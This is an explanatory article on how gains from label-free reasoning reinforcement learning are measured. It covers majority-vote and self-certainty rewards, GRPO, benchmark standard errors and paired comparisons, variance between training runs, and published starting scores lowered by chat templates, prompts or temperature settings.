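# Evaluation pitfalls in claims of improvement from label-free reasoning reinforcement learning

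## What is label-free reasoning RL, and how are its gains measured?

Label-free reasoning reinforcement learning (label-free RL) trains a language model to solve problems, mostly in mathematics, without an answer key. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates responses, a program gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. The reward for a mathematics problem is usually 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. Label-free RL instead computes the reward from the model's own outputs, for example from how many responses end in the same answer or how concentrated the token probabilities are on a few tokens.

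The main appeal of label-free RL is its lower cost. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that labels are expensive to collect and become harder to trust as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. They call the approach unsupervised RL with verifiable rewards. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use the term RL from internal feedback. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the term test-time RL because they train on the same questions that they then score. The reported gains can be very large. *TTRL*'s headline result is a rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on a hard competition benchmark. Judging how much better at mathematics such a model has become requires knowing how the reward works and how the score is computed.

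### One training step

Each training step begins with a question that has no answer attached. The model writes several responses, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. An answer extractor, a small program that looks for the final answer in each response (often inside a "boxed" expression), reduces each response to one value. A reward function converts these values into numerical rewards, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights. Zuo and colleagues draw 64 responses per question for the vote and keep 32 for the weight update. Zhao and colleagues use seven responses per question and process 128 questions in each update.

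The most common label-free reward is the majority-vote reward. For responses y₁ to yₙ to the same question:

R(yᵢ) = 1 if the answer in yᵢ is the most common answer among y₁, …, yₙ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that eight responses to one question end as follows.

| Final answer | Responses | Reward of each | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 24 | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
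| 60 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| none found | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

The answer 36 wins with three votes of eight. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this is a plurality rather than a strict majority, but "majority" is the usual term. The rewards are the same whether or not 36 is correct. If it is, they match those that an answer key would have given. If the correct answer is 24, the update pushes the model towards three wrong responses and away from two right ones, while the other three responses get 0, as they would have with the key. The response with no extractable answer is one of those scoring 0, so the update also discourages responses that ramble without stating an answer.

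The last column of the table comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most of these studies use to turn rewards into weight changes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others written for the same question:

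Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, rₙ) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, rₙ)

Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, and it applies to every token in the response. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a positive advantage means the response scored above the group's mean, and a negative one means it scored below. In the example, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantage is +1.29 for the three rewarded responses and −0.77 for the other five. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on a completion's value relative to its peers. When the vote is unanimous, all eight rewards are therefore equal, every difference from the mean is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update apart from any penalty term.

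GRPO also inherits PPO's clipping term, which limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective on one batch of responses. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) divides the token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the response, and clips this ratio to a band around 1, for example 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had probability 0.50 and its response has a positive advantage, raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.60. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability helps only down to 0.40. Clipping does not reduce the penalty for moving a probability in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no clipping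 or other penalty. When the trainer makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is 1 at the time of the update, so clipping has no effect.

A further term subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model (the model before the RL run). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The penalty's weight varies between studies and is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.005 in the main runs of Zhao and colleagues. Later variants of GRPO change other parts. *OR Else* lists DAPO, which among other things handles groups that give no useful signal, and Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias that can favour longer responses.

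### Rewards for confidence

GRPO will accept any number as a reward, even the result of a coin toss. Zhao and colleagues use this freedom to do without votes and without an extractor during training. Their method, Intuitor, rewards each response for its self-certainty. Write pₜ for the model's probability distribution over the next token at position t, T for the number of tokens in the response, V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and U for the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability 1/V. Then:

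self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V · pₜ(j))

The other confidence reward in frequent use is negative token entropy. Entropy, H, measures how spread out a distribution is:

negative token entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j)

A four-token vocabulary shows how both formulas work. If the model gives each token probability 0.25, self-certainty is 0 and negative entropy is −1.39, their lowest possible values. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, self-certainty rises to 2.08 and negative entropy to −0.17. Both formulas reward a peaked distribution, but negative entropy can never exceed 0, whereas self-certainty keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely. Neither formula includes the final answer. They are used in the hope that models tend to be less confident where they are wrong, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work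 in which self-certainty helped to pick good responses out of a batch. But averages over tokens can also rise for reasons unrelated to mathematics. A study by He and colleagues found that training on entropy rewards for long enough led the model to repeat high-probability tokens.

### The benchmarks and the models

Most of the evidence comes from a few sets of competition problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 questions a year, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes them easy to check by program. The commonly used AMC 2023 set has 40 questions from the less difficult American Mathematics Competitions. MATH-500 has 500 questions from a larger collection called MATH, whose problems are rated from level 1 to level 5 in difficulty. One question is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME, 2.5 on AMC 2023 and 0.2 on MATH-500. Many MATH-500 answers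 are expressions rather than plain numbers, so a checker has to decide whether two different-looking answers are equal. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) parses AIME and AMC answers and compares them with the answer key, but uses another language model, GPT-4.1, to judge MATH-500 answers.

AMC scores from different papers are not always comparable, because the name can refer to different problem sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) uses the 40-question set, while *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* uses 83 problems from 2022 and 2023. Zuo and colleagues write only "AMC", but two of their single-response scores, 53.0% and 38.6%, equal 44 and 32 correct answers out of 83 and are impossible on 40 questions.

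The models are small by current standards. Zuo and colleagues use models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), Zhao and colleagues report their main mathematics results on models of 1.5 and 3 billion, and He and colleagues use a 1.7-billion-parameter model for their default experiments. Nearly all have openly published weights, and Alibaba's Qwen family appears throughout. The published results therefore do not directly describe frontier systems, which have far more capacity and have already gone through heavy post-training. Zuo and colleagues also reported gains on a few open models that had already had extensive reasoning training, including an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, but these models are still far from the frontier.

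### From responses to a score

A model that samples its tokens can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so papers usually summarise several responses per question. Here are four questions with four responses each.

| Question | Correct answer | Answers in the four responses | Correct responses | Most common answer correct? | Any response correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
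| A | 12 | 12, 12, 12, 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| B | 7 | 7, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| C | 40 | 8, 8, 15, 2 | 0 | no | no |
| D | 25 | 25, 25, 9, 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

The average accuracy over all responses, avg@4, is 6 out of 16, or 37.5%. It estimates pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, and many papers report it as pass@1. The accuracy of the most common answer, maj@4, is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The share of questions with at least one correct response, pass@4, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Users can find the majority answer without an answer key. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any response is correct, even though a user would still have to pick that response out from the wrong ones.

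Some papers instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, and generate one response per question. Greedy and sampled scores can show different gains for the same method. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues report that avg@16 rises from 7.7% to 15.8% with training. Their greedy comparison for the same model and benchmark shows 20.0% both before and after training, with the starting score taken from another paper. A paper that claims improvement needs to state which score it uses, the value of k and the sampling settings for both the starting and trained models.

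### What a higher score can mean

Even when the score is precisely defined, it can rise because the model has gained new problem-solving ability, uses its existing ability more reliably, or complies better with the test's format, or because of measurement error. The first two are real changes in how the model handles problems, while the last two are artifacts that raise the score without any improvement in the model's mathematics.

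Training has added new ability if the trained model solves questions that the starting model practically never solves, however many attempts it gets. The usual evidence is an increase in pass@k at large k, but this evidence is imperfect because only the final answer is checked. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so a model that makes enough varied guesses will sometimes hit the right one.

The table can be used to show a gain in reliability. Suppose training moves all the probability on each question to the answer that was already the most common. Questions A and D go to four correct responses out of four, B falls from one to none, and C stays at none. The average rises from 37.5% to 50%, maj@4 does not change, and pass@4 falls from 75% to 50%. No new question has become solvable. He and colleagues call this kind of change sharpening, and they show mathematically that repeated majority-vote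 training moves the model towards it, provided that the winning answer stays the same throughout. The improvement is still real, because a user who asks once gets a correct answer more often. Such gains in reliability are not limited to label-free training. In *DeepSeekMath*, where the reward came from a model trained on judgements of correctness, GRPO raised MATH accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7%, but repeated sampling showed that maj@k had improved and pass@k had not. The paper tentatively concludes that RL made correct responses that were already within reach more likely, without adding to the model's fundamental capabilities.

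Format affects benchmark scores because the scoring program can only mark an answer it can extract. A response can contain the right working and still score zero if it never states a final answer, states it in a form the program misses, or runs past the length limit. A very low starting score is a warning sign of this problem. In the results of Zhao and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model gets 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model gets 67.3%. After Intuitor training, the smaller model reaches 71.1%. It is unlikely to have learned nearly all of its grade-school arithmetic from a reward for confidence, and the paper describes its output before this training as repetitive. Some of the gain of about 71 points must come from writing coherent responses that end in a readable answer, but the two scores alone can't show how much.

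Measurement error includes anything that changes the score without a meaningful change in the model's behaviour. One source is luck in sampling, since two extra correct answers on a 30-question test add almost seven percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on mathematics benchmarks also shift with decoding settings, prompt wording and even hardware, so a trained model and its starting model can score differently under different test conditions when they would score the same under identical ones. Selection adds to the error because a researcher who tests many checkpoints and reports the best will tend to report one whose score was raised by luck.

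## Could the gain be chance on a small benchmark?

Scoring the same model twice on AIME usually gives two different results, because the model samples its responses. The score also depends on which questions were set, and one year's AIME contains only 30 of the many that the organisers could have chosen. A gain is evidence of improvement only if it is large compared with both effects. Statisticians measure each effect with a standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a difference that large only about 5% of the time.

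### Response sampling and question sampling

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to separate the two effects. Suppose that a benchmark has n questions, that the model writes k responses to each, and that pᵢ is its chance of answering question i correctly on any one attempt. The two standard errors of avg@k are:

response-sampling error = √(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k) / n

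question-sampling error = √(Var(pᵢ) / n)

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. It is 0 for a question that the model always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the model solves the question half the time. Averaging over k responses divides this variance by k. Var(pᵢ) measures how much the success rate differs from question to question, and it doesn't depend on k, so generating more responses can't reduce the question-sampling error. The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

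The table applies the formulas to a 30-question test on which the model averages 30%. In the equal case, every question has a success rate of 0.3. In the uneven case, some questions are much easier than others and Var(pᵢ) is 0.1. All errors are in percentage points.

| Responses per question | Equal: response error (also the total) | Uneven: response error | Uneven: question error | Uneven: total error |
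|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

With one response per question, the total is 8.4 points whether or not the questions are equally hard. With 16 responses, it falls to 2.1 points if they are equally hard, but only to 6.0 if they are not. Real benchmarks resemble the second case.

Which sampling error matters depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that only the error from sampling responses is relevant if one cares about a fixed set of questions for its own sake. A claim that the model has improved at competition mathematics must also account for the error from sampling questions, because the claim covers questions outside the test.

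Greedy decoding gives the same response every time, which removes the response-sampling error but makes every pᵢ either 0 or 1. At an average of 30%, this raises Var(pᵢ) to 0.21 and the question-sampling error to 8.4 points, which equals the total error for a single sampled response. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) just to get a steadier score. In his example of a true/false test with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, switching to greedy decoding triples Var(pᵢ), from 1/12 to 1/4.

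### Comparing two models on the same questions

A claim of improvement concerns the difference between two scores. If the two models answered different sets of questions, the squared errors of both would add up. Usually they answer the same set, and a question that is hard for the starting model tends to be hard for the trained model too. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. It subtracts the two success rates question by question and computes the standard error from the variance of those differences:

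paired error = √(Var(dᵢ) / n), where dᵢ is the trained model's result on question i minus the starting model's

Here is an example with five questions and exactly known success rates, so that only question sampling matters.

| Question | Starting model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
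| Average | 0.42 | 0.50 | +0.08 |

Treating the two columns as unrelated gives the 8-point gain a standard error of 26 points, while pairing them gives 3.7 points. Pairing removes the large variation in difficulty, which affects both models in nearly the same way. AIME has too few questions for either figure to support a formal test. Wang applies the usual conversion to probabilities only above about 100 questions, so the 1.96 rule is approximate on AIME.

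Pairing works best when combined with repeated sampling. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at 50% accuracy. An unpaired comparison with one response per problem needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing or averaging over repeated samples alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) on 500 software tasks. With one prediction per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

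A paired test requires the result for each question, not just the two averages, so readers can rarely run one on a published claim unless the paper releases its outputs.

### How many questions does a small gain need?

A test can also fail to detect a real gain. Its power is the probability that it finds a true effect of a given size, and 80% is the usual target. For a true gain δ and a per-question difference with variance v, Miller's formula for the number of questions is:

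n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The variance v has three parts: the variance of the true differences between the models, and each model's average pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by its number of responses.

For a gain of 3 points, δ = 0.03. Suppose the true differences have a variance of 0.008 and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averages 0.096 for each model. With one response per question, v is 0.008 + 0.096 + 0.096 = 0.2, and the formula gives about 1,700 questions. With 16 responses, the last two terms shrink to 0.006 each, v falls to 0.02, and about 175 questions are enough. Miller's own example, with v = 1/9, requires 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

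The same formula gives the smallest gain that a fixed test can reliably detect. For AIME's 30 questions, this is about 23 points when v = 0.2, and about 7 points with 16 responses per question and v = 0.02. For MATH-500, the corresponding figures are 5.6 and 1.8 points. AIME can therefore confirm a large gain, but it is poorly suited to ranking methods that differ by two or three points.

### What repeated scoring shows

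Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores vary by chance by scoring nine open models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the random generator). The study covers labelled RL and supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions) but not label-free RL. However, the sampling error of a score has the same form whichever reward was used to train the model.

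The study reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the most variation on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The upper end is hard to reconcile with independent sampling. With one response per question, the standard deviation from response sampling can't exceed 9.1 points on 30 questions or 7.9 points on 40, even if the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. In the study's later re-evaluation, every AIME standard deviation is below 9 points. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs. Still, a standard deviation of 5 points is enough to hide most differences between similar methods. The study recommends at least ten runs for small benchmarks, and averaging ten runs divides the response-sampling error by about three.

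Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models under one standard set-up, with ten runs for AIME and AMC. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model for the three Open-RS models, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over it on several benchmarks. In the re-evaluation, their models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and none was significantly better than the starting model. The researchers also plotted the improvements from recent methods on this starting model, and all of them fell within the spread of its individual runs.

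That comparison is stricter than necessary, because an average over ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR, which was also trained with RL from the same model, averaged 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points. Based on the published standard deviations, that gain is about 3.2 standard errors of response sampling, while the best Open-RS gain, 2.6 points, is about 0.9. Hochlehnert and colleagues also single out DeepScaleR as a robust improvement. They found significant gains from labelled RL on Qwen2.5-Math base models too, most clearly on larger benchmarks. On MATH-500, for example, the Oat-Zero method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 64.3% to 79.4%.

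The choice of questions needs separate attention. In the same group of models, LIMR, another labelled RL method, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, a gain of about six standard errors of response sampling. On AIME 2025, its score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Running the 2024 test more times would only have measured the gain on those questions more precisely. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such cases as overfitting to the older benchmark, though with 30 questions a year, the difference may also partly reflect which questions each test included.

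Test conditions can shift a score further. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8. Repeating the evaluation on five computing clusters gave AIME 2024 averages up to 8 points apart for an Open-RS model and 6 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Some of the difference between clusters is probably chance. If a single run has a standard deviation of 6 points, five averages of ten runs each will typically span about 4 points on identical hardware.

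The comparison of evaluation software has the same problem. One model scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with another, over three runs each. The gap is four correct answers out of 90, which is less than one standard error if the questions are equally hard. It is safest to score the starting and trained models with the same settings, software and machines.

### How large are the label-free gains in standard errors?

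The main tables of Zuo and colleagues give scores before and after majority-vote training, without error bars. Readers can estimate the response-sampling error from the scores and the number of responses per question (16, or 4 for reasoning models with long outputs). The estimates below treat all questions as equally hard. For a given average score, this assumption gives the largest possible error, so the values in the last column are minimums.

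| Model | AIME 2024 before | After | Responses per question | Gain | Error of the gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 16 | +27.3 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 | 46.7 | 16 | +19.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16 | +8.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 16 | +5.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 | 69.2 | 4 | +17.5 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
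| Ministral-8B | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16 | +2.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.9 | 2.5 | 16 | +0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Luck in sampling responses does not explain the headline rise from 12.9% to 40.2%, and luck in sampling questions doesn't easily explain it either. Suppose that training turned 27% of the questions from never solved to always solved and left the others unchanged, an extreme case with a large variance between questions. The standard error from question sampling would then be 8.1 points, and the gain would still be more than three times as large. However, the model trained on these same 30 questions, so no standard error can measure how well the gain carries over to new ones.

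The rise from 51.7% to 69.2% looks almost as impressive but is much less certain, because it depends on a quarter as many responses. It is probably not pure chance, but its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 30 points, and that excludes the uncertainty from question sampling. If uneven difficulty halved the average pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the gain would be about four standard errors.

The last two rows support no conclusion about mathematical ability. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9 correct responses out of 480 to 12. Ministral-8B went from 6 to 16, which just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a single question could account for all ten extra correct responses. A change of this size would not pass the threshold at higher scores. Around 30%, the difference between two avg@16 scores has a standard error of up to 3 points, so a change of one or two points could easily be chance.

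These figures also help reconcile two results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose avg@16 rose by 8.1 points while its greedy score stayed at 20.0%. The greedy score is based on only one response to each of 30 questions, so it could easily miss a gain of that size.

Differences between label-free methods are usually smaller than gains over the starting model. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proposes SCOPE, which takes the model's confidence into account when voting and splits the responses into subgroups. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, SCOPE scored 52.7%, and replacing the confidence component with plain majority voting lowered the score to 47.7%. The paper presents this drop as confirmation that plain voting is an unreliable guide to reasoning quality. If the paper used 16 responses per question, as the fractions in its AIME 2024 scores suggest, the 5-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors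 under the equal-difficulty assumption. The corresponding difference for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is 2.1 points, or 0.8 standard errors. All eight such comparisons, over two models and two years of AIME, favour the full method, and this agreement is better evidence than any one of them. But the eight comparisons share four scores of the full method, so a single score that was high by chance would bias two of them.

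### Would a second training run give the same gain?

The calculations so far concern evaluation seeds, which change the test responses of one trained model. A training seed changes the training itself, for example the order of the questions and the responses the model samples during training. Sampling sixteen responses per question measures one trained model more precisely, but they all still come from a single training run. The formulas for response sampling don't cover variation between training runs, because a bad run can lower the success rate on many questions together.

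Researchers often train only once, mainly because of the cost. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) scores 16 responses to each AIME question and states that these responses are not independent training seeds. Its standard GRPO run took 120 to 144 hours on a TPU cluster, and its other methods took 168 to 192 hours.

Most published repeated runs use labelled RL, and the amount of variation differs between studies. Averages over several benchmarks can be quite stable. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), three GRPO runs had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points on the average of six mathematics benchmarks, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six benchmarks. Their AIME 2024 scores ranged more widely, from 24.2% to 26.5%, but sampling 16 responses per problem could produce that much variation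 even if the trained models did not differ. For code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) measured standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 at 32 billion.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found far more variation in one model and almost none in another. Their seeds changed only which 2,048 problems the model trained on. Over six benchmarks with 32 responses per question, five GRPO runs on MiniCPM5-2B-Base scored between 24.7% and 34.7%, while three runs on Qwen3-4B-Base scored between 22.9% and 23.3%. The two weakest MiniCPM runs also wrote very short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens. Comparing only the worst and best MiniCPM runs would show a 10-point gain, even though both used the same algorithm.

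On AIME alone, which of two methods appears better can depend on the training seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, on three seeds, using 256 responses per question to leave little response-sampling error. Cue-GRPO's pass@1 was 0.1 points lower than GRPO's on one seed, 1.0 higher on the next and 0.5 lower on the third. The main experiment used the seed with the 1.0-point lead. Cue-GRPO's pass@256, however, was higher on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

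Small benchmarks also make training runs appear to vary more than they do, because each run's score includes its own error from sampling responses. *SD-Search* (2026), a study of models that learn to use a search engine, reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets of more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a set of 125.

Evidence from majority-vote training itself is scarce. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) trained two models with majority votes and two with correct answers, then evaluated all four after ten steps on 134 hard questions, with 64 responses per question. Runs with the same reward differed by roughly 0.7 to 2.2 points, depending on the measure. Two runs per reward give only a rough idea of the variation, and ten steps are too few to show whether a run breaks down later. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which also uses no labelled data, found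 standard deviations of at most 1.2 points over three seeds of a small Gemma model.

Two or three runs can score similarly even when training occasionally fails. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned the same model three times on Greek reasoning examples, changing only the seed. This was supervised training, not RL, and the evaluation used greedy decoding, so response sampling did not add variation to the scores. Two runs scored 76.2% and 76.4%, and the third scored 68.7%. With only the two higher-scoring runs, the estimated variation would have been almost zero.

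The number of runs needed depends heavily on this spread. For two methods trained on separate seeds, the power formula becomes:

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a measured value of 5 points and finds that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. With a standard deviation of 1 point, four runs per method would be enough to detect a 2-point gain. Using the same seeds for both methods can also help. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter models varied by about half a point between seeds, but the new method's lead over GRPO was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points.

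In a comparison with the starting model, only the trained model's score varies between training runs, because the starting weights are fixed. Even if that variation had a standard deviation of 5 points, the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% would be almost five standard errors. The 8.1-point gain of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would be about 3.5 standard errors if the standard deviation were 1 point, but only 1.5 if it were 5.

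## Was the starting model measured fairly?

Repeating a test makes a measured gain more precise, but it can't correct a test setup that makes the starting score too low. If the setup suits the trained model better than the starting model, every repeat overstates the gain. Label-free RL is prone to this problem because many of its starting models are base models, which have mainly learned to continue text. A base model's score can change by 20 points or more with the text around the question, while an instruction-tuned model handles most ways of asking a question because it has had further training on requests and replies.

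### How the prompt and settings lower a score

One common cause is the chat template, a fixed wrapper that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, often with a general instruction at the top. Instruction-tuned models learn from text in this wrapper, but it can be unfamiliar to a base model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the template's effect on MATH-500 with greedy decoding. Scores are percentages.

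| Model | Without template | With template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2 | 50.6 | −21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6 | 40.0 | −27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 | −4.8 |

Averages over 16 sampled responses show nearly the same losses for the two base models, 20 and 28 points.

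RL can turn this handicap into an apparent gain. Suppose researchers train and test Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template. If its coherent solutions agree on an answer more often than its incoherent ones, a majority-vote reward makes coherent solutions more probable. The score can then rise from 50.6% towards 72.2%, which the model already scored without the template. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in their own RL runs and concluded that the gains largely reflected adaptation to the template and only brought the model up to its no-template score.

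Missing instructions can have a similar effect, because a base model given only a question may not reason step by step or state a final answer. Researchers can add an instruction to do so, or use a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved problems before the question so that the model continues the pattern. Without either, the Llama 3.1 8B base model got 1.6% on MATH-500, against 43.6% for its instruction-tuned version. Some of that gap probably reflects how the researchers posed the questions.

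Adding one sentence to the prompt can greatly raise a model's score without any training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with various rewards, including random ones. In a follow-up post, the team reported that adding "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt, with no training, raised the MATH-500 score by 15.0 points for this model and by 24.2 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The team then inserted the question into meaningless placeholder text from a typesetting package. With this prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.4 points higher than with Qwen's default prompt, and higher than with the prompts of two other research groups. The placeholder text contains no mathematics, so the extra correct answers must come from ability that the model already had but did not show with the default prompt.

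Decoding settings also affect the starting score, though not always in the same direction. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures tended to improve accuracy in the nine models they studied, so a temperature near 0 could understate a starting score. But for the two Qwen base models in the table, greedy decoding scored 1 to 4 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.7. A tight limit on response length can also lower a score by cutting off solutions.

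Researchers can test the wrong starting model. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training with ordinary rewards, originally measured gains against a checkpoint from the previous pass over the training data instead of the one from which RL began. Correcting this reduced the reported gain on AIME 2025 from 40.0 points to 1.5 and turned a loss of 0.8 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, into a gain of 9.5. Nearly all the starting scores had matched between result files, and only the recorded file path revealed the mistake.

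### An audit of seven papers

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) challenges published starting scores most directly. It examines seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning. Three proposed confidence rewards, one rewarded agreement among the model's own answers, and *Spurious Rewards* included a majority-vote run. The other two relied on correct answers.

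Chandak and colleagues audited the papers without running any models. They compared each paper's starting score with either the official score from Qwen's developers or the score measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues. (Prabhu worked on both projects.) Where a paper described its test conditions, they suggested what might have lowered its starting score. In most papers, they found that the starting score was so far below the outside figure that the size of the improvement was unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in the outside evaluation. They argued that better prompts, settings and answer parsing could achieve the same improvement without changing any weights.

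Some of these comparisons favour the starting model, because Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts, while some of the trained models answered without worked examples. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this is not entirely fair, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples, which require no training. Their comparison is a sensible test of whether RL is worth using, but it does not measure how much RL changed the model.

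*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the audit by Baobao Algorithm Notes, describes answer-format problems in two of the confidence papers. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, which rewards low entropy, the starting model often failed to follow the answer format for GSM8K. With the usual boxed format, the starting model scored higher than the trained model. Zhao and colleagues tested the starting model for Intuitor, their self-certainty method, without worked examples and in an unsuitable format, and the trained model did not surpass the official few-shot score.

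The summary attributes the weak starting scores in three other papers to low temperatures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (the third confidence paper) and *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* used settings such as 0.1. The VeriFree paper, which trains the model to make reference answers more probable, used 0, although Qwen's documentation warns against that setting for the Qwen3 models. For *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the paper on agreement between answers, Baobao Algorithm Notes reports an unusually low starting score but offers only a suspected cause.

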